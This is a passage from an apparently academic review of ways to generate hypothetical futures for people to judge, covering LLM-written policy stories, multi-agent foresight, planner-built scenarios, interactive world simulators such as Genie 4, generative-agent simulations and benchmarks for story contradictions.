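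GPT-4's stories make inconsistent assumptions about how readers respond to labels, which is an empirical question. Mary becomes more sceptical when she sees one. In another pair of stories, a fabricated scandal drives a politician out of a race in the original, and in the rewrite a label leads news consumers to pay attention to a fact-check. In a third, a journalism graduate called Emily sees a label on a misleading headline and trusts the article more, because she takes the label to mean that a human editor has reviewed it. This gets the law roughly backwards, since Article 50 exempts text from disclosure if it has gone through human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

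In its rewrites, GPT-4 had to show a world with the law in force without resolving the harm. It followed that second requirement in Emily's rewrite, where she ends up as troubled as before, but not in Mary's, where the label solves her problem. Some of the variation in the results may therefore come from how closely GPT-4 followed an instruction, rather than from the law or anyone's values.

The plausibility ratings don't settle the matter, because two incompatible stories can both be plausible. But they do suggest a problem in the labour theme. For changing job roles, the rewrites lowered severity by 1.1 points, one of the largest falls in the study, but they also lowered plausibility by 0.7. Both ratings also fell for job loss and unemployment, though the falls in plausibility weren't significant. Perhaps raters found it hard to believe that labelling articles would protect journalists'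 jobs. In the stories about loss of control, however, severity fell by a full point while plausibility rose slightly.

Barnett and colleagues justify trusting GPT-4 with cause and effect by citing studies in which language models identified causal relationships well enough to be useful, and they hope to draw on that knowledge. However, the same studies mostly recommend expert supervision, and GPT-4 scored about 70% on one cited test of formal causal reasoning. Barnett and colleagues describe their results as perceptions of impact and say that policy experts should check whether the effects in the stories are realistic. They see the method as a way to decide which policies deserve an expensive pilot. It seems reasonable for that purpose, since a wrong guess about $q$ would lead to a wasted pilot rather than a bad law.

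The design could also separate the two quantities. For each original, GPT-4 could write one version in which readers heed the label, one in which they ignore it, and one in which they take it as a seal of approval. Raters would score all three, and experiments on how readers treat labels would supply the weights for combining the scores. A fourth version, rewritten under an irrelevant law, would show how much the severity ratings change just because GPT-4 rewrote the story. Each rater would have more to read, so the study would cover fewer harms, but the cleaner comparisons would probably be worth it.

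### Chains of consequences from six agents

Barnett and colleagues told the model which harm to write about. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) later named only a technology and let the model find the harms. They automated the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method normally done with pen and paper. Participants write a new development in the middle of the page and ask what happens next. They then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds, moving from direct consequences to distant ones.

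They applied it to four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative using old messages, and an app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. On the nine-point scale that engineers use for technological readiness, the chatbot is at 9, the most mature level, and the assisted-dying app is at 2.

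Each wheel used six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, which worked separately and were each assigned an attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In the third round, each agent had to name a systemic consequence, meaning one with significant effects on, for example, public health, fundamental rights or society at large. Each agent then sorted its own consequences into risks and benefits, and another model merged the duplicates. The researchers ran the procedure 30 times for each technology. A run on the griefbot produced 110 consequences on average, of which 58 were risks, and 47 remained after merging.

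In a pilot without the six adjectives, more than 90% of the last-round consequences were risks. With the adjectives, the optimistic agents produced more benefits, while the pessimistic ones still produced mostly risks. The balance between good and bad futures therefore largely reflected the researchers' choice of adjectives rather than a forecast by the model.

Switching models changed the number of consequences more than their variety. In ten test runs each, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 generated a little over 80 consequences per run, and GPT-5 generated about 122. Social consequences dominated with all three models, and environmental ones were almost absent.

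#### How people judged the risks

For comparison, 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople filled in Futures Wheels of their own, some with an AI assistant. Other experts then rated the resulting risks without knowing where they came from. A group of 170 rated the agents' risks, and a separate group of 120 rated the human ones. Seven senior specialists, whom Fröhling and colleagues call domain leaders, rated some of both.

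The experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. The share was much lower in the human lists. For the griefbot, only 12% of the risks that experts had identified without AI counted as systemic. But raters found the risks on the human lists more likely and more severe, though less novel.

The gap in systemic risks is probably smaller than it looks. The agents' prompt contained a definition of "systemic", and their output is full of words like "widespread", "globally" and "at scale". One griefbot risk is that lawsuits over AI avatars will overload judicial systems worldwide. A rater with a definition of systemic risk on the screen can label this risk systemic without believing that griefbots would cause it.

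In interviews, the leaders were more sceptical. They judged about 75% of the risks to be systemic, and they disagreed a good deal among themselves. Of the two who assessed the death app, one put the share at 58% and the other at 92%. One leader doubted that anyone could trace a collapse of social cohesion back to griefbots. Another pointed out that data breaches happen with any AI, not just this one.

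They also added 19 concrete risks that the agents had missed. A child might tell the toy that someone is hurting them, and neither the school nor the police would hear of it. Children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy they love. Discarded toys would add to electronic waste, an example of the environmental harms that the models rarely included.

The concrete risks look more useful for learning about values. The example of the child and the toy gives raters something specific to judge. If they read only that social cohesion will weaken, they have to imagine what that would be like, and different raters will imagine different things. Fröhling and colleagues recommend starting from such individual experiences and working up to their effects on society. Their chains seem best suited to the first of the six steps, deciding which futures to ask about. A language model could then turn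 a promising chain into a story.

### Scenarios from a planner

Both of these studies let a language model decide what causes what. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) leaves that decision to an analyst and treats scenario writing as a planning problem, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from one state to another. The analyst writes down every event that can happen, what each event requires and what it changes. The analyst also lists what the actors want, what the organisation is worried about, and which uncertainties (the "drivers") should distinguish one scenario from another. A logic solver then finds one sequence of events for every combination of driver values that it can reach within a fixed number of events.

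Their running example is a simplified version of an exercise at the oil company Shell in 1972, before the Arab oil embargo. The drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether there is war in the region. Five events are possible:

- war breaks out;
- an oil-importing country resupplies its ally, which requires a war;
- the cartel imposes an embargo, which requires the resupply and a united cartel;
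- the cartel splits;
- the importer's economy grows, which requires a divided cartel.

With at most three events, these rules allow 14 sequences, including the one in which nothing happens. The solver rejects ten of them because they contain a war or a split that leads to no later action. It rejects two more because the importer's economy, which is Shell's concern, ends where it started. In one of the two remaining scenarios, war breaks out, the importer resupplies its ally, and the cartel responds with an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

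A rater or a critic can inspect every assumption here, which is impossible with GPT-4. If someone thinks a divided cartel could also maintain an embargo, they can change the relevant line and run the solver again. The solver also doesn't favour likely or familiar outcomes, because it only determines whether a combination can be reached.

Some assumptions about what makes a good story remain, however. Abdelwahed and colleagues borrowed from research on storytelling the rule that each event should connect to the rest. In one rejected sequence, war breaks out, then the cartel splits, then the economy grows. These events could all happen, but the sequence fails because no later event depends on the war. The rule makes scenarios readable, but many events in history lead to nothing in particular.

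In a larger case study, they modelled conflicts between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, using 65 kinds of event and data up to the end of 2020. The six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or not, which gives $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ combinations. The solver reached eight of these combinations using at most five events. Three wars broke out among these countries in the following five years, and each is the outcome of one of the eight scenarios.

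This is less impressive as a forecast than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the model after the wars had happened and present it as an illustration, not a test. A scenario can also match a war's outcome but get the events wrong. In the scenario for a war between Iran and the United States, Iran masses its forces and strikes first, whereas the fighting between the two countries in June 2025 began with American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites.

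That difference would matter a great deal to a rater, because people judge wars partly by who started them and why. But the solver treats all routes to the same outcome as one scenario and returns whichever it finds first, so a different run may return another route. The two drafts about the memory clinic had the same problem. An analyst can reduce it by making such details drivers. If "who struck first" is a driver, the solver has to return a separate scenario for each answer.

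The method becomes harder to use as the future gets stranger, because scenarios can contain only events that the analyst has listed. For conflicts between countries, the researchers could start from an existing catalogue of event types. For shipping, they compiled the events from the literature on supply-chain risk. For the town with the memory clinic, someone would have to list everything that people might do after deleting a memory, which is the work a generator was meant to save them.

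### What people decide and what the generator decides

| | People specify | The generator decides | How people judged the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | the harm, the country, the year, the text of the law, the style | characters, plot, and how everyone responds to the law | raters scored both versions on four scales |
| Fröhling and colleagues | the technology, six attitudes, three rounds, the meaning of "systemic" | every consequence, and whether it is a risk or a benefit | experts scored each risk for likelihood, severity, novelty and usefulness, among other things |
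| Abdelwahed and colleagues | possible events, their causes and effects, actors' aims, drivers, the maximum number of events | which outcomes are reachable, and which route leads to each | the researchers compared the outcomes with later events |

Researchers could combine the methods by having a planner fix the sequence of events and a language model write it up as a story of a few hundred words. They could then inspect the causal assumptions, and raters would get something easier to read than a list of events. The language model would still set the tone and the characters, which could influence the ratings, but the planner would determine whether the law works.

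None of this evidence concerns the distant future. The stories about AI-generated news and the planner's case studies are set five years ahead. The death app is more speculative, but it extends services and debates that already exist. Fröhling and colleagues note that human–computer interaction researchers rarely look 10 to 50 years ahead, and they recommend combining their method with others for horizons of 5 to 25 years. The high plausibility scores for stories set in 2029 are therefore weak evidence of how raters would receive a story set in 2080, because neither the raters nor the model would have much to compare it with.

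The written-scenario studies also stop before the sixth step. The averages that Barnett and colleagues report apply only to the stories that people rated. A value model trained on the same data could in principle score new stories, and it would be less affected by the confusion between values and causal assumptions. A rating of Mary's story is good evidence of how the rater feels about a reader escaping an echo chamber, even if labels never have this effect in practice. Someone could then use the value model to score outcomes and take the probabilities of those outcomes from a better source than GPT-4.

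Such a model would require asking raters different questions, though. The raters scored how bad a harm was and how many people it could affect, but they weren't asked which of the two worlds they would rather live in. If the law in a story saved Mary from her echo chamber but bankrupted her local newspaper, a low severity score might not reflect the loss of the newspaper. The model would also have no ratings for the 11 harms that GPT-4 couldn't depict, so its predictions about discrimination and physical harm would have to be based on stories about other things.

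## Interactive and visual world simulators

Someone who reads about the memory clinic has to picture the waiting room, the staff and the people leaving. An interactive world simulator generates the scene as moving images that the rater can walk through. Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with one of the researchers behind its Genie simulators, explains that, unlike a video game, the simulator has no game engine running in the background. If a ball rolls when somebody bumps into it, it rolls because the model predicted that it would. A written description is enough to start from, so nobody has to build the clinic by hand.

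### How the simulator produces a world

The simulator starts from a text description or a picture. The user then does something, such as taking a step forward, and the model predicts the next frame of video. That frame joins the ones before it, the user acts again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. In symbols:

$$o_{t+1} \sim p\big(o_{t+1} \mid o_{t-k}, \dots, o_t,\; a_t,\; c\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $a_t$ is the user's action, $c$ is the text that describes the world, and $k$ is the number of earlier frames the model can use. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes this cycle for the company's first family of world models, where actions can be camera movements, robot commands or audio.

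The formula resembles the one for ReQueST's simulator, but that one needed only the current state, which was supposed to contain everything relevant. A single picture leaves out relevant information. For example, if the rater is facing the reception desk, the frame doesn't show the door behind them, so the model has to get the door from earlier frames or make up a new one.

In Oasis, a Minecraft clone from 2024, a new world replaced the old one whenever Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground. Presumably the model was no longer using the earlier frames that showed where he had been, only frames of sky or ground.

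Giving the model a longer memory is difficult because it has little time to generate each frame. At 24 frames per second, it must finish a frame about every 42 milliseconds, and one minute of history is already 1,440 frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that the model has to take account of a growing history several times a second as new inputs arrive. Other methods store the scene as an explicit three-dimensional model, which keeps objects where they were. Parker-Holder and Fruchter prefer to generate frame by frame because it makes the worlds more dynamic.

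Even with a perfect memory, errors would pile up. Suppose that in each second there is a probability $\varepsilon$ of a mistake that a rater would notice, such as a chair that disappears. If the mistakes are independent, then

$$P(\text{no mistake in } n \text{ seconds}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, a one-minute visit has a 55% chance of being free of mistakes, a two-minute visit 30%, and a five-minute visit 5%. For nine in ten five-minute visits to be free of mistakes, developers would have to cut the error rate to about one mistake per 2,800 seconds.

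Mistakes aren't really independent, which probably makes matters worse. Each flawed frame becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model is soon working from pictures unlike the real footage it learned from. Developers can reduce this problem by training the model on its own outputs, flaws included. Runway's *Research Papers* list describes a system trained this way, Solaris, which generates a computer interface frame by frame in response to mouse movements. The training is meant to keep the interface coherent over long sessions.

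### What the simulators of late 2026 can do

Progress on memory has been quick. In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Genie 2 kept a world consistent for up to a minute and could redraw things that had been out of view. In August 2025, Genie 3 extended this to several minutes and let users change the weather or add characters by typing. Genie 4 came out in October 2026 and adds sound and talking characters.

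| | Picture | Length of a session | What persists out of view | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | 720p, 24 frames per second | a few minutes | about one minute of visual memory | selected academics and creators at first, then US subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan from January 2026 |
| GWM Worlds 2 (September 2026) | 720p, 24 frames per second, with sound | no preset limit | no figure at launch | research preview |
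| Genie 4 (October 2026) | photorealistic, with sound; no resolution at launch | a few minutes | objects and details can drift | trusted testers at first, then eligible AI Ultra subscribers from 18 November 2026 |

The access dates for Google's simulators come from Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, and Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*. The main rival is Runway's GWM Worlds 2. According to *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (Runway, 2026), users define the setting, characters and physical rules, then type actions for any character or for the scene as a whole. Sessions have no preset length, but a world can keep generating new frames long after it has lost information about the old ones.

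World Labs, which the chipmaker AMD is buying, is another competitor. According to its *Research & Insights* page, it announced its Atlas model in September 2026, followed by a real-time version on 5 November and a release with developer tools a week later. Such tools matter to researchers, who need to start hundreds of sessions from the same description and record what happens in each.

The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. But Google had already claimed that Genie 3 stayed consistent for several minutes, with one minute of visual memory, so the newspaper's figure may refer to the memory rather than the whole session. Either way, a rater has enough time to look around the memory clinic but not to live through a week in the town.

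Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists several limits that would matter for this kind of research. Objects can shift or vanish, particularly in long sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around a lot. A rater would recognise this as a fault in most worlds, but in a town where people delete their memories, they could take a photograph's disappearance from a wall as part of the story. Legible text often appears only if the description contained it, so the clinic's consent form would probably be gibberish unless someone had included its wording in the description.

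Genie 4 can't yet accurately model complex interactions among several independent agents, which is its most important limitation for judging a society. Google DeepMind named the same problem for Genie 3 a year earlier. A crowd in a waiting room may look convincing, but whether the town's families grow apart or its courts stop trusting witnesses depends on thousands of people responding to one another over years. A few minutes of video can show the result of such a process, but a person or another system has to work out what that result would be.

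#### Looking right and being right

Google DeepMind describes these limits but doesn't measure them, and it doesn't explain how it arrived at its figures in minutes. A convincing picture is weak evidence of accuracy. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* points out that a model can show a ball rolling down a hill convincingly without having learned any physics, and concludes that it would be premature to trust such a model to predict the consequences of complicated decisions.

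Physics-IQ, a benchmark published in early 2025, supports the distinction between realism and accuracy. Motamed and colleagues filmed simple physical events, such as objects falling or colliding, and had video models continue the footage. A score of 100 meant that the continuation was as close to the real recording as a second recording of the same event. No model reached 30. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, even though its clips were the hardest to tell from real ones. These models are several generations old and produced fixed clips, so their scores don't carry over to Genie 4. But there is no obvious reason to assume that a realistic simulation is now also an accurate one, and raters can see only how realistic it looks.

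Accurate physics hardly matters for many questions about values. Unrealistic splashing in the clinic's fountain won't change anyone's opinion of deleting memories, but a woman's expression when her son mentions someone she no longer remembers might change it a great deal. Physics benchmarks don't test whether a simulator gets that expression right.

### Simulating people and institutions

Language models are better suited to simulating courts, families and elections, because people have written about these at length. The two main designs are text-based world simulators and multi-agent simulations. In a text-based world simulator, one model tracks a situation and describes the results of each action. In a multi-agent simulation, many copies of a model each play one person, and social events arise from their interactions.

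Early results for the first design were poor. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the exact state of a simple text game and an action, and asked for the new state. GPT-4 predicted non-trivial changes correctly at most 59.9% of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is $0.599^{10}$, or 0.6%. Much stronger models exist now, but errors still compound, as they do in video. A simulator that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without an error.

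*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023), the best-known multi-agent simulation, put 25 characters in a small virtual town. Each had a written record of its experiences, which a language model used to recall relevant events, draw conclusions and plan the day. The researchers gave one character the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. Word spread from character to character, and five of the twelve who were invited came. Human judges found the characters believable, but such a test can't show much more than that, because there was no real town to compare them with.

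A 2024 follow-up, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, compared agents with the real people they were modeled on. Park and a larger team interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. On questions from a long-running social survey, the agents matched people's answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. The agents' raw accuracy was below 85%, since people didn't repeat all their own answers.

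In 2025, Peng, Toubia and colleagues published a less encouraging set of 19 studies, which compared people with "digital twins" built from detailed data about them. The twins were about 75% accurate, but their answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.2, and models given only a person's demographics were just as accurate. Accuracy can be high despite the low correlation because, when most people answer a question similarly, a twin can score well by always giving the typical answer, without capturing anything about how people differ.

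Typical answers might be good enough for estimating how many residents would use the memory clinic. They would be a serious problem if the town's future depended on a small group with unusual views, such as people who refuse to speak to anyone who has deleted a shared memory. All these tests also involve present-day people and questions. When the topic is a clinic in 2080, an agent built from a two-hour interview about someone's present life has to extrapolate just as much as a value model does.

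If such agents play the residents, their mistakes affect the future that people then judge, much as GPT-4's assumptions about labels affected the stories about the AI Act. If the agents replace the raters, their ratings have the same weakness as the model-made judgements in *PRIMT*. The six agents that Fröhling and colleagues used did neither; they brainstormed consequences separately and never reacted to one another.

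Video and language models are also starting to merge. Genie 4 relies on Google's Gemini models to interpret prompts and plan what happens next. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini wrote a multi-step plan and passed the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation was running. A researcher might be able to script a social future the same way, with a multi-agent simulation or a planner like *Polyscene* determining the events and the video model only depicting them. Without such a script, the language model would decide how the characters respond, and the rater would be even less likely to notice this than in a written story.

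### When raters take different paths

In an interactive simulator, raters who make different choices see different things, while a page of text is the same for everyone. Suppose a visit to the town has five points at which the rater chooses among three options, such as whether to enter the clinic, talk to a family outside or go to the town hall. That makes $3^5 = 243$ paths, slightly more than the 234 raters in the study by Barnett and colleagues. If that many raters chose at random, about 93 paths would go unvisited, and 38% of the raters would each take a path that no one else took. The probability that two given raters took the same path would be 0.4%.

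People don't choose at random. If 70% of them take the same option at every point and the others split evenly, the chance that two raters share a path rises to 4.4%. The most popular path would then get about 39 ratings, while a path made up entirely of unpopular choices would almost certainly get none. Unpopular choices may well lead furthest from ordinary life, to the situations the method is supposed to cover.

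In practice, raters would have even less in common than calculated here, because they can move freely in a world simulator and the model samples each frame at random. Two people who make the same five choices can still see different things.

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct for differences between the people who take one path and those who take another. Suppose half the raters are worried about the clinic, visit the archive of deleted memories, and would rate the town 4 whatever they saw. The other half are relaxed about the clinic, visit the park, and would rate the town 8 whatever they saw. The archive path averages 4 and the park path 8, so visiting the archive seems to lower ratings, although what people saw had no effect on them. With more raters, the averages would be more precise, but the four-point gap would remain.

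One way to make the ratings comparable is to fix the path. Everyone makes the same visit in the same order, or the researcher randomly assigns people to one of a few paths. But then raters might as well be watching a film, and the study misses whatever they would have discovered by looking where they wanted.

Replay keeps some of that by letting one rater explore freely and showing a recording of the visit to several others. The researcher should show the recorded video rather than feed the same actions into the simulator again, since the second run could turn out differently. Because the explorer and the watchers saw the same frames, any consistent gap between their ratings would suggest that making the choices affects the judgement. It would be better to replay visits by many explorers, because with only one, everyone would be judging what that person found interesting.

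With checkpoints, raters explore freely but give their ratings at set moments, such as on arrival, after leaving the clinic and at a family dinner a year later. If the simulator returns everybody to the same situation at each of the five points, only $5 \times 3 = 15$ stretches need ratings instead of 243 paths. With 234 raters and evenly spread choices, each stretch would get 78 ratings. But choices would no longer have lasting consequences. Somebody who deletes a memory at the second point would have it back by the third, so raters couldn't judge the lasting effects of deleting it, which is the most obvious question about the clinic.

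How similar raters' experiences need to be depends on the study's purpose. An average score for "the town" means little if everyone saw a different town. A value model can use ratings of different paths, as ReQueST did, because it learns from a description of what each rater saw. But if no two people rate the same thing, researchers can't tell whether a low score came from a bad future or a strict rater. A sensible compromise would be to have every rater judge the same two or three recordings and then explore on their own. The recordings would show how strict each rater is, and the exploration would add ratings of more paths.

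### Science fiction science

Psychologists have run experiments on imagined technologies for years, mostly without a shared name for the practice. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose calling it science fiction science. Researchers immerse present-day participants in a simulated future, randomly assign them to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. They do this to learn how a technology will affect people while the technology is still easy to change.

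Their main example is their own work on driverless cars. In experiments from 2016, participants read short descriptions of unavoidable accidents. As citizens, they wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred cars that protect their passengers. The Moral Machine, a website with illustrated dilemmas, later collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. It used a conjoint design, in which researchers vary several features of each case independently to work out how much weight each one gets. More recent studies put participants inside the dilemma with virtual reality.

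The same people gave different answers as citizens than as buyers, which should worry anyone who plans to use a world simulator. A first-person view puts the rater in the position of one resident or visitor, so it may well draw out a buyer's judgement when the researcher wants a citizen's. Researchers could easily test this by showing some raters a town from street level and others the same town from above.

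Other studies had to fake the technology. In one, people took orders from a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck automatically, while hidden experimenters controlled its decisions. In another, participants used a mock app that presented its recommendations as those of an AI chocolatier. Simulated Mars missions are more elaborate, with crews living in purpose-built habitats.

#### What makes the results believable

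Researchers can't check an experiment about the future against that future. Rahwan and colleagues identify three ways such an experiment can mislead. Participants may be unable to predict how they would feel, which is hard even in familiar situations. The technology may turn out differently. About 20 years ago, for example, surveys asked people how comfortable they would be with using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but nanotechnology didn't develop in that direction. Society may also change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

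Most of Rahwan and colleagues' safeguards deal with the participants. Participants fill in what the experimenter doesn't describe, sometimes from science fiction they know, so the experimenter should supply as much context as possible. Measuring behaviour inside the simulation also helps, because a sudden switch to a questionnaire breaks their immersion. Rahwan and colleagues rank the methods by realism, from text through pictures and virtual reality to full physical settings, but they leave open when the extra realism is worth the effort. They also warn that an elaborate simulation might push participants towards the experimenters' vision of the future.

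World simulators make much of this realism available without a team of designers. They also add details that a written description leaves out, and everyone who watches the same recording sees the same details, which should make raters agree more. That agreement could be misleading, because warm light and smiling nurses in a simulated clinic will shift all the ratings in the same direction, whereas readers will imagine the clinic differently, some as cold and others as cheerful, and their differences partly cancel out in the average. Researchers could guard against this by generating many versions of the clinic from one description and showing each version to only a few people.

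Rahwan and colleagues can only recommend choosing the topic carefully to limit the other two dangers, a wrong guess about the technology and a changed society. They suggest choosing technologies at level 4 (a small-scale prototype) or above on the nine-level scale of technological readiness, with effects that would appear soon and be moderate in size. People can say now whether they would accept parents choosing traits for their embryos, but an experiment can hardly show how this would change the stigma attached to those traits over decades. Anti-ageing treatments that let people live for centuries would change so much at once that participants couldn't imagine the result. For AI, they recommend studying narrow applications, such as automated medical triage, rather than scenarios in which it transforms civilisation.

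Fröhling and colleagues deliberately went below the limit with their assisted-dying app, which is at level 2. They argue that people struggle to imagine the effects of such immature technologies and that language models might do it for them. This argument doesn't address Rahwan and colleagues' main reason for choosing level 4, which is that a more mature technology is more likely to resemble its simulated version. Using a language model to produce more consequences doesn't make an early guess about the technology any more accurate.

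A town with a memory clinic in 2080 breaks nearly all of these rules. But Rahwan and colleagues want to predict how people will react to something that is really coming, which is a different goal from learning what people value. If a rater finds it dreadful that a mother has deleted her memories of her son, that judgement is informative even if no such clinic ever opens. It still depends on the rater understanding what that life would be like, so the danger that people misjudge their own reactions is just as great.

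There is no well-known study in which people used a current world simulator, such as Genie 4 or GWM Worlds 2, to judge the values of an unfamiliar society. A lesser-known one may exist, since Rahwan and colleagues complain that research of this kind has no journals or search terms of its own. Their examples go no further than virtual reality and staged settings. Google DeepMind and Runway propose using their simulators for entertainment, robotics and training AI agents, and the public has had access to Genie 3 only since January 2026. The closest experiment with human raters is by Rahtz and colleagues, whose clips showed apples in a small arena.

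## Checking consistency and judging plausibility

Screening, the third of the six steps, checks whether a generated future contradicts itself and whether it could happen. A story contradicts itself if a resident of the town with the memory clinic deletes every memory of her brother's funeral, then describes the flowers on his coffin two pages later. A story in which the whole town uses the clinic and nobody ever goes to court over a deleted memory is consistent but hard to believe.

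If a scenario contradicts itself about whether deletion works, it describes two futures, and a single score can't show which one the rater had in mind. Raters may also mark down a consistent but implausible future because they don't believe it.

People who write scenarios seem to find consistency easier to achieve than plausibility. Wicke (2022), in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, trained people in a technique from intelligence analysis and had them write scenarios of what might follow if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The scenarios were significantly more likely to be high quality in coherence than in the other criteria, which included plausibility.

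### What counts as a contradiction

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict test for contradictions, with three conditions. An earlier passage must establish a fact, outright or by unavoidable implication. A later passage must establish a conflicting claim about the same thing at the same time. Nothing in the later passage may explain the change. Missing information doesn't count as a contradiction, and the paper assesses plausibility separately. The resident who remembers the flowers meets the first two conditions, but if the later passage mentions that she has just found a photograph of the coffin, there is no contradiction. In a town where people routinely change what they remember, many cases will depend on whether the later passage explains the change.

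*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) starts from a similar definition but widens it to count a statement as an error if the rest of the story, together with what readers believe about the world, implies that it is false. One example is a fairy tale retold in a modern setting, where a horse talks to its owner and nobody reacts. The text never rules out talking horses, so the error depends on the reader's belief that horses can't talk. This makes the boundary between consistency and plausibility less sharp, particularly for a story set in 2080, where it is unclear which present-day beliefs still apply.

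### How often generated stories contradict themselves

ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in Stories*, measures contradictions in long fiction. It has 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some give only a minimal plot, and others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then searches each story for 19 types of error and has to quote the two passages that conflict. These are some of the results:

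| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but only because its stories were about an eighth of the requested length. Errors grew roughly in proportion to length. Most models also made more errors when they were given a minimal plot and had to invent the rest, much as they would if a researcher gave them a short brief about a town in 2080.

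Most of the errors concerned facts or time, such as a character's eyes changing colour or snow falling on a July afternoon. Li and colleagues report that contradictions cluster around the middle of the story, at 40 to 60% of its length. Their averages for individual types of error are mostly a little earlier, between 34 and 49%, and the facts that the errors contradict appear at around 20 to 24%. Contradictions have to come after the facts they contradict, but that alone doesn't explain the clustering, because if both passages were placed at random, the later one would come on average two thirds of the way through. Part of the reason could be that the checker catches fewer errors towards the end of a long text.

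Error rates depend heavily on the checker. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, ran an adapted version of the benchmark with a different judge. They found 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the model wrote the story in one go. These figures follow the original code, which counts each type of error at most once per story. Counting every contradiction gives 8.0 and 9.3. Models from 2026 are unlikely to contradict themselves ten times as often as GPT-4o did, so the new judge is probably much stricter or much better at finding errors.

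At 300 words per scenario, the lowest of these rates would mean one contradiction in about 300 scenarios, and the rate of 8.0 would mean one in about four. Neither is a good estimate, because a short text offers less to contradict, but the two differ so much that readers can conclude little from a single published rate.

Keeping notes helps a model avoid contradictions. Wan and Chen had the model maintain a structured record of each character's current state, past events that could matter later, and promises to the reader not yet fulfilled. This cut contradictions from 9.3 to 6.4 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 8.0 to 6.8 for GPT-5.6 Luna. For Luna, an ordinary running summary did slightly better, at 6.7. Chen and colleagues tested interactive stories, in which a simulated player chooses what to attempt, and found that extra planning and memory components didn't reliably improve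 consistency. In their comparison of five Qwen models, larger models kept the story going for longer but weren't reliably more consistent.

They also score how much happens in each story, because a story can avoid contradictions by never developing. Researchers who keep only the drafts in which a checker finds no fault will likewise tend to select futures in which little changes.

### How well checkers find the errors

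Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories to measure how many their checker misses. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 160 real errors for every 100 the checker reports.

Two professional novelists found far fewer, about 14 or 17% depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. This doesn't show that people are bad at the task, because the novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, which is less than five minutes per story if they worked eight hours a day. But people who rate futures for a study may well read just as fast, so researchers shouldn't count on them to catch what the screening missed.

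Sclar and colleagues built their test, FlawedFictions, from human-written stories of under 1,200 words, mostly old tales. A language model picks a fact from the first act and rewrites the story as if that fact were false. A program then joins the original first act to the rewritten later acts, and human annotators check that the result contains a real error. The benchmark has 207 such stories and 207 unaltered ones, so guessing which stories contain an error would be right 50% of the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 76% right, the same as a group of undergraduates studying English. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, most models scored close to 50% and the best reached 61%. Letting models reason for longer mostly made little difference.

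People overlooked details, while models reported faults that weren't there, for example when a character was bluffing. Models also sometimes treated magic in a fairy tale as an error. An automatic checker that did the same could reject the memory clinic itself.

Shortening and updating stories introduced new errors. The best checker flagged 31% of a set of original fairy tales but at least 45% of their model-written summaries. For modern retellings, the rate rose from 14% to between 27% and 53%. Some of these flags are surely false alarms, given how many originals the checker flagged, but others are clear errors. In one summary, a dragon in a year-long sleep chases the prince because the model left out the dragon's brothers waking him. A model writing a hypothetical future could easily make the same mistake when it has to fit decades of change into 300 words.

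These models are old, and there don't seem to be published scores on FlawedFictions for the leading models of 2026. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which trains models on the benchmark, still quotes 53% for one open model and 63% for o3-mini. In newer work on a different task, Chen and colleagues had three language models vote on contradictions in interactive stories, and the majority matched human labels 86% of the time. That is encouraging, but they gave the judges a much stricter definition, so the figure isn't comparable with the 76%.

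### Checking the skeleton before writing the story

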